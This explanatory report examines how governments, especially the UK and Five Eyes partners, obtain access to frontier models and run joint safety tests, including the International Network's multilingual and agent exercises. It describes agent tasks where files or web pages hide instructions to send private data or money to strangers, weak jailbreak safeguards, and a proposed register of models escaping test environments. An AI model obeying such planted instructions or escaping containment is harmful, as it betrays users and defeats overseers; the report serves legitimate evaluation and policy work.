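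An early start explains more. Britain set up an AI taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, in the spring of 2023 with £100 million. Canada and Australia started later, so neither had much to offer Anthropic when Mythos appeared. Japan doesn't fit this explanation well, because it opened its institute in February 2024, only three months after Britain opened its own. A three-month head start can't account for a gap this large two years later, so what each country did with the time must have mattered more.

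That points to money and staff. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. Britain's first £100 million alone was several times as much per year of work. UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100 is also clearly larger than the AI Office's 36 people, although the two figures are not directly comparable because enforcement includes legal work.

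Staff on this scale also give developers a reason to cooperate. A company gains from giving early access if the testers find a flaw before its customers do. A small institute that mostly repeats public benchmarks offers the company little in return for the extra security risk. Access has also helped UK AISI build its staff, because good researchers join partly to work on unreleased models.

Google DeepMind's base in London is a weaker explanation for Britain's advantage. DeepMind has helped make the city a good place to recruit AI researchers, and UK AISI's leaders include people who worked at the company. But it has no control over Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and Britain's access to those models is the best documented. If having a leading laboratory nearby were decisive, Britain's advantage should be clearest with Google's models, but there is no sign of that in the published record.

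Britain's direct agreements with the developers are probably the best single explanation for its access. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes. This was before the United States had an AI safety institute and ten months before the US–UK memorandum on joint testing. To turn Sunak's promise into a working arrangement, Britain still had to build a team that the companies would trust with an unreleased model.

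Intelligence ties may also have played a part. Anthropic may have felt safer giving Mythos to a country whose agencies could advise on protecting it, and it would have had no reason to say so publicly. Still, UK AISI's early agreements and large staff explain most of the difference in access, including why Canada and Australia had to wait. The UK's lead was fragile because those agreements were voluntary, so UK AISI had no means of requiring access when Anthropic left it out of Mythos 5.1.

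### What outsiders lack

Non-members can obtain model access more easily than classified expertise. The evidence that members have an advantage is stronger for classified expertise, though much of it is indirect.

New Zealand and Ireland each have about five million people and a small national cyber security centre, but only New Zealand is in the Five Eyes. Neither had access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it. Ireland's centre wrote in its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* that it had reviewed the published technical material and that the model was unavailable for independent testing. New Zealand's centre, however, was talking to partners and vendors who had used the model, though it did not say whether those partners included American or British agencies.

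GCSB, the signals agency that oversees New Zealand's centre, says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to the country, and that the alliance gives it support, technology and intelligence it could not otherwise obtain. The claim is plausible and fits the terms of the UKUSA agreement, though GCSB has an interest in praising its partnerships. Ireland has no equivalent arrangement, so if each country opened a testing institute next year, New Zealand's would have a better chance of learning what state hackers can do.

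The other differences in access that can be shown are fairly limited. Outsiders have no standing route to signals intelligence like the one the five members share. They also can't receive American nuclear weapon design information, and neither can Canada, Australia or New Zealand. No government outside the United States is known to have the classified cyber benchmark that the NSA is building. The last two gaps therefore affect most of the alliance as well.

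Outside the alliance, the European Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform that the EU's Joint Research Centre is helping to develop. Techzine reported that it was due by the end of 2026. The platform should spare the EU another long argument about safeguards, since a developer could inspect one approved system instead of negotiating each time. It would provide the computing facilities for a test but not the knowledge of threats.

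France, by contrast, runs its institute, INESIA, under the government secretariat for defence and national security and involves the national cyber security agency, ANSSI. On paper, this gives French testers a route to classified expertise that doesn't depend on Washington. How much the French agencies actually contribute is as hard to establish as it is for GCHQ.

EU ministers were discussing further steps at the start of December. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek report based on Politico, describes Hungary's earlier proposal for a law that would place independent evaluators in frontier laboratories. They would see models much earlier than the AI Act now allows. But the EU has few frontier laboratories, so most of the evaluators would have to work in the United States, where EU law has no force unless the companies or Washington accept it.

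Secrecy hides the most important point of comparison, which is whether members share what they learn from a model that only one of them has. In April, the NSA could have used Mythos to find a flaw in a common router and sent the details to CSE and ASD through ordinary Five Eyes channels. Canada and Australia would have benefited from the model two months before they received it, and no list of Glasswing partners would show this. But the United States could also have warned France or Japan about the same flaw, so evidence of one such exchange would not be enough to compare members with other countries. That would require knowing how often each country received warnings and how detailed they were.

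On 24 June, a member of the public in New Zealand asked GCSB for its assessment of losing Mythos and Fable, and for any correspondence about the loss with Five Eyes partners. GCSB postponed its decision on the request until 21 August because it needed to hold consultations (Marcus, 2026, *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*). The website that hosts the request lists the outcome as unknown.

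## Joint testing without classified material

The joint tests involving the most governments took place outside the Five Eyes, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Six of its ten members do not belong to the alliance. Published accounts mention no unreleased models or classified tasks, so the tests are a good guide to how far governments can cooperate without an intelligence alliance.

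### Ten members, four of them from the alliance

When Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024, they also committed to developing an international network, according to the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* from Canada's industry department, ISED. The US institute founded the Network that November. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country outside it.

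The Network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members dropped that name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The Network now focuses on the science of measuring what advanced models can do.

The United States still helps set the agenda. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the areas of agreement reached there reflect much of CAISI's work, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST gives openly national reasons for taking part, including the aim to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

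The United States has become less involved in the tests. It helped lead a pilot in November 2024, but the reports on the two later exercises do not list it as a participant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts it as absent only from the third exercise.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document for outside organisations that test models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep useful logs. The members planned to work on agents next. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise later than July 2025, so the Network's recent output seems to be mostly guidance.

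### Testing chatbots in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore's institute led it and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full English set had 699 prompts, all from existing datasets, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set.

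*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes scored the answers. Singapore ran the prompts on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Reviewers at the participating institutes then judged the answers in their own languages. Where a reviewer and the judge model disagreed, the reviewer's verdict counted.

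On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest.

The judge model was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model gave a warning and then harmful help, and the judge model accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need.

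Local knowledge mattered for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright safeguards in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Each participant reviewed only one to three languages, usually with few reviewers, and the main results come from a single run.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cyber security. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.

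There were three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails and it does not refuse the user's request.
- The user asks for something harmless but risky, such as emailing a person who shares a name with several other contacts. The agent passes if it does the task safely or asks for clarification.

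Singapore gave the agents simulated tools, so they sent no real emails or payments. Two other models judged the full record of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers. Human reviewers then supplied the verdicts used for the pass rates. Singapore kept the models' verdicts off the main review sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers.

The agents did badly. In English, they passed about 40% of the tasks across both models. The larger, closed model averaged about 46% across all languages and passed about 57% in its best one. The smaller, open-weight model averaged about 23%, and its best result was about 35%.

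The best result in the earlier chatbot exercise was about 99%, but only on a narrow part of the test. The fair comparison is with the agents' best results on particular risks, which reached about 60% to 70%. Even then, the difference is too large for the small number of tasks to explain. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a score of 57% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 65%.

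But the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, and the agent scores mix safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not use the tools or because it refused, and such failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A pass rate of 40% therefore does not mean that the agents did something harmful in the other 60%. The drop from the earlier exercise suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but it does not reliably show how much harder.

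The judge models disagreed with people more often than in the chatbot exercise, by about 23% and 28% on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient.

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges to learn how the set-up affects a score. One set was Cybench, which the Americans had used in the 2024 tests of Claude and o1. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. The virtual computers had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some scores may have been too low.

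### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the University of the Witwatersrand, reviewed the published record of all three exercises to see what each member did. They distinguish contributing to a test from controlling it. An institute that writes tasks or checks translations learns something, but the institute that runs the models and builds the scoring tools decides how the test works and can repeat it later.

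| Member | In the Five Eyes | Documented model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | All three exercises |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Pilot and agent exercise |
| Australia | Yes | Chatbot and agent exercises |
| United States | Yes | Pilot |
| Japan | No | Chatbot exercise |
| France | No | Agent exercise |
| South Korea | No | Agent exercise |
| European Union | No | Agent exercise |
| Canada | Yes | None |
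| Kenya | No | None |

Alliance membership doesn't predict who ran the models. Singapore has the fullest record, while Canada's role was close to Kenya's. Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cyber results. The record doesn't show whether it wanted a larger role. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests alongside Britain and Australia.

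Australia took part in both later exercises before its government had announced an AI safety institute. It drew on researchers from the national science agency's Data61 unit, the University of New South Wales and small specialist organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The department doesn't mention ASD, the signals agency. It names Japan as one of the leaders of the agent exercise, but the technical report names only Singapore and Britain.

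### What the exercises pass on

Members gain translated tasks, a scoring guide, experience in spotting bad results and contacts at nine other institutes from these exercises. The chatbot datasets are on a public website, so non-members can use them too.

Members do not get early access to models. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were open to anyone, and nothing in the reports suggests that a developer supplied an unreleased system for the agent tests. The exercises also lacked classified threat knowledge. NSA specialists had read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts in 2024, but in the Network's cyber tests, institutes from five members read the transcripts themselves. They could see where an agent got stuck, but published accounts don't mention anyone who could tell them whether a hostile state's hackers get stuck in the same place.

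The gap exists because sharing carries risks for the leading institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes ask two questions before sharing anything with the Network. Would it expose a company's private information? If it leaked, would it help someone misuse AI or build more powerful systems?

If the answer to both is no, she thinks the institutes should by default share testing standards, software and lessons about how to build an institute. Detailed test methods and the results of tests on released models need case-by-case decisions. Access to unreleased models and pre-release test results should stay out of the Network for now, though an institute might share them bilaterally with "specific trusted allies". Her list is a fairly good prediction of what the Network has done. It also explains the limits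 without invoking intelligence ties, because companies' fear of losing trade secrets would produce much the same result.

### What evaluators should disclose

In February 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open what information evaluators should share. Canada's institute offered an answer to that question in July.

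The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from the position that evaluators should be open about their work. They should explain a test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 should come with its 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Readers would then see that a rival model scoring 87 may not be better.

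The Canadians would withhold dangerous test data, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons; techniques for defeating safeguards; and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training their models on the answers. Evaluators would give the public the least detail. Trusted bodies such as governments could get more under suitable controls, and developers might need a full account of the weaknesses in their own models.

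The Canadian institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreak methods. UK AISI gave the Americans an unpublished jailbreak in 2024, and under this approach Japan, France or Kenya could receive one too, which would extend the sharing of sensitive test methods beyond the Five Eyes. This is only a suggestion, and the other members have not said they will follow it. Thurnherr is more cautious, because methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also help attackers if they leak.

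The Canadian institute would allow weapons and cyber datasets to be shared only in limited cases, with vetted recipients who need the material. This is close to the usual test for handling state secrets, but it applies to any sensitive dataset, classified or not.

### Ways to bring outsiders closer

The Canadian paper comes closest to proposing unclassified summaries. An evaluator who cannot release a dataset would describe how it was made and checked, and might add invented examples. A government could do the same with a secret test. It might tell Japan that a model can now carry out a certain kind of attack on factory equipment, without naming the software flaw involved.

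Japan could act on that by warning its manufacturers, but it could not check the finding or run the test on the next model. A summary detailed enough to be useful might also let a clever reader work out the secret, so the Canadians want evaluators to consider what others could infer. Under originator control, the agency that supplied the secret would have to approve the wording.

No government appears to have publicly proposed having a cleared host run classified tests and return only the scores, but NIST launched an unclassified version in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, organisations can submit a dataset to learn how leading models perform on it, and developers can submit a model to learn how it compares with others on hidden data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

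With a secure version, an ally such as France could send its own questions to an American host and get scores for a model it isn't allowed to have, or send a French model and get scores on secret American tasks. Neither side would have to give its most sensitive material to the other's testers, though the host would see whatever it received.

A score alone can mislead. Suppose the host reports that a model solved 30 of 100 secret tasks. If technical faults affected 28 of the 70 failures (40%, the worst rate in the Network's cyber tests), the model's real score could be anywhere from 30 to 58, and France would have no transcripts to narrow the range. The host could also withdraw the service. Adan and colleagues argue that access on terms set by others can deepen dependence, and they want participants in joint tests to get direct access to models and to lead at least one part of the work.

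Britain has included staff exchanges in its plans with the United States, Canada and Australia, and could in principle make similar arrangements with Singapore or Japan. Visiting testers learn unwritten practices, such as how to tell from a log that a tool has broken. Thurnherr counts lessons about running an institute among the safest things to share.

Exchange visitors could see classified work only if they had a clearance that the host accepts, so most visitors from outside the alliance would see only unclassified work. Even that access could end suddenly. The American order of June 2026, for instance, would have barred a British or Japanese secondee from any test that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Small institutes may also be reluctant to lose their best people for a year.

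France and Japan already have general agreements with the United States on protecting secrets, but no government appears to have publicly proposed one specifically for AI tests. Such an agreement could settle in advance which buildings and networks are secure enough, who may see a test question, and whether testers may reuse the question on other models. That would save time when a developer gives testers only a few weeks before releasing a model.

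But the United States could sign such an agreement and still refuse every request. The agreement also couldn't give the other country a right to a company's model.

**A wider circle of trusted states.** Thurnherr's trusted allies need not be the Five Eyes, and the Canadians would extend some trust to all ten members of the Network. Others want to go much further. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the Network to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers set up by the 193 member states. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October 2026 for an international body to set standards for containing dangerous models and keep a register of serious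 incidents.

Every participating country could learn from a register how models had escaped their test environments, which would help a new institute avoid the same mistakes. The scientists want the register to become public eventually. It could fail if companies or governments withheld the worst cases, as they might if rival states were reading it.

Britain's plan for the G20 to agree on AI principles is another broad effort. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Principles are also easier to share than evidence, and every additional state trusted with a secret makes a leak more likely. A group of 20 or 193 governments could agree on how to report a test result, but it is hard to imagine any of them giving the whole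 group a secret test.

### Should governments build on the Five Eyes?

Few people seem to have argued publicly for or against basing AI testing on the alliance itself. The case on each side rests mainly on the alliance's record and on more general comments about AI governance.

Supporters can point out that the five countries already have approved networks for exchanging secrets and accept one another's security clearances. Britain and Canada evidently see some value in these arrangements, since they chose Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting when they renewed their AI partnership in October 2026. Building the same arrangements with the EU could take years. ENISA's talks with Anthropic over a single defensive tool took more than three months.

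Critics can argue that the alliance's networks belong mostly to signals agencies and that most AI tests don't need them. For example, Singapore coordinated two exercises across nine participants with an open-source toolkit and a scoring guide. The networks also don't help testers persuade developers to hand over models, which has often been the harder problem.

Secrecy is a more basic objection. If five governments announce that a model is dangerous based on a classified test, nobody else can check the test for mistakes, and the Network's exercises found plenty of them. Finlay argues that science has to be open to challenge and that governments should not settle the rules for AI in private. She was criticizing the G7, but an intelligence alliance is much more closed.

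Supporters would answer that some tests have to stay secret whoever runs them. Even the Canadian institute, which argues for openness by default, would not publish detailed questions about weapons. The five could keep a small set of secret tests and publish everything else through the Network. This is reasonable as long as the secret set stays small, but classification tends to spread from a secret finding to every report that draws on it.

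The alliance's membership also fits the work badly. It excludes Singapore, whose institute is the only one known to have run models in all three joint exercises, and includes New Zealand, which has nowhere to run them. The alliance would also have fewer native speakers to call on, and the automated judges were weakest in languages that few officials in the five countries speak. Supporters could reply that a small group leaks less, and that Canada found people to review Cantonese and Farsi without outside help. The first point is a good reason to keep secret material within the alliance, but not the rest of the testing.

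The remaining concern is dependence on Washington, since the American restrictions of 2026 affected the Five Eyes partners too. Supporters can fairly say that the Network has the same weakness, because most leading developers are American, and that close allies at least have contacts they can call when access stops. But an institute that relied on secret American tests as well as American models could lose both at once. One that had built its own tests could still run them on open-weight models, or on a closed model once it went on sale.
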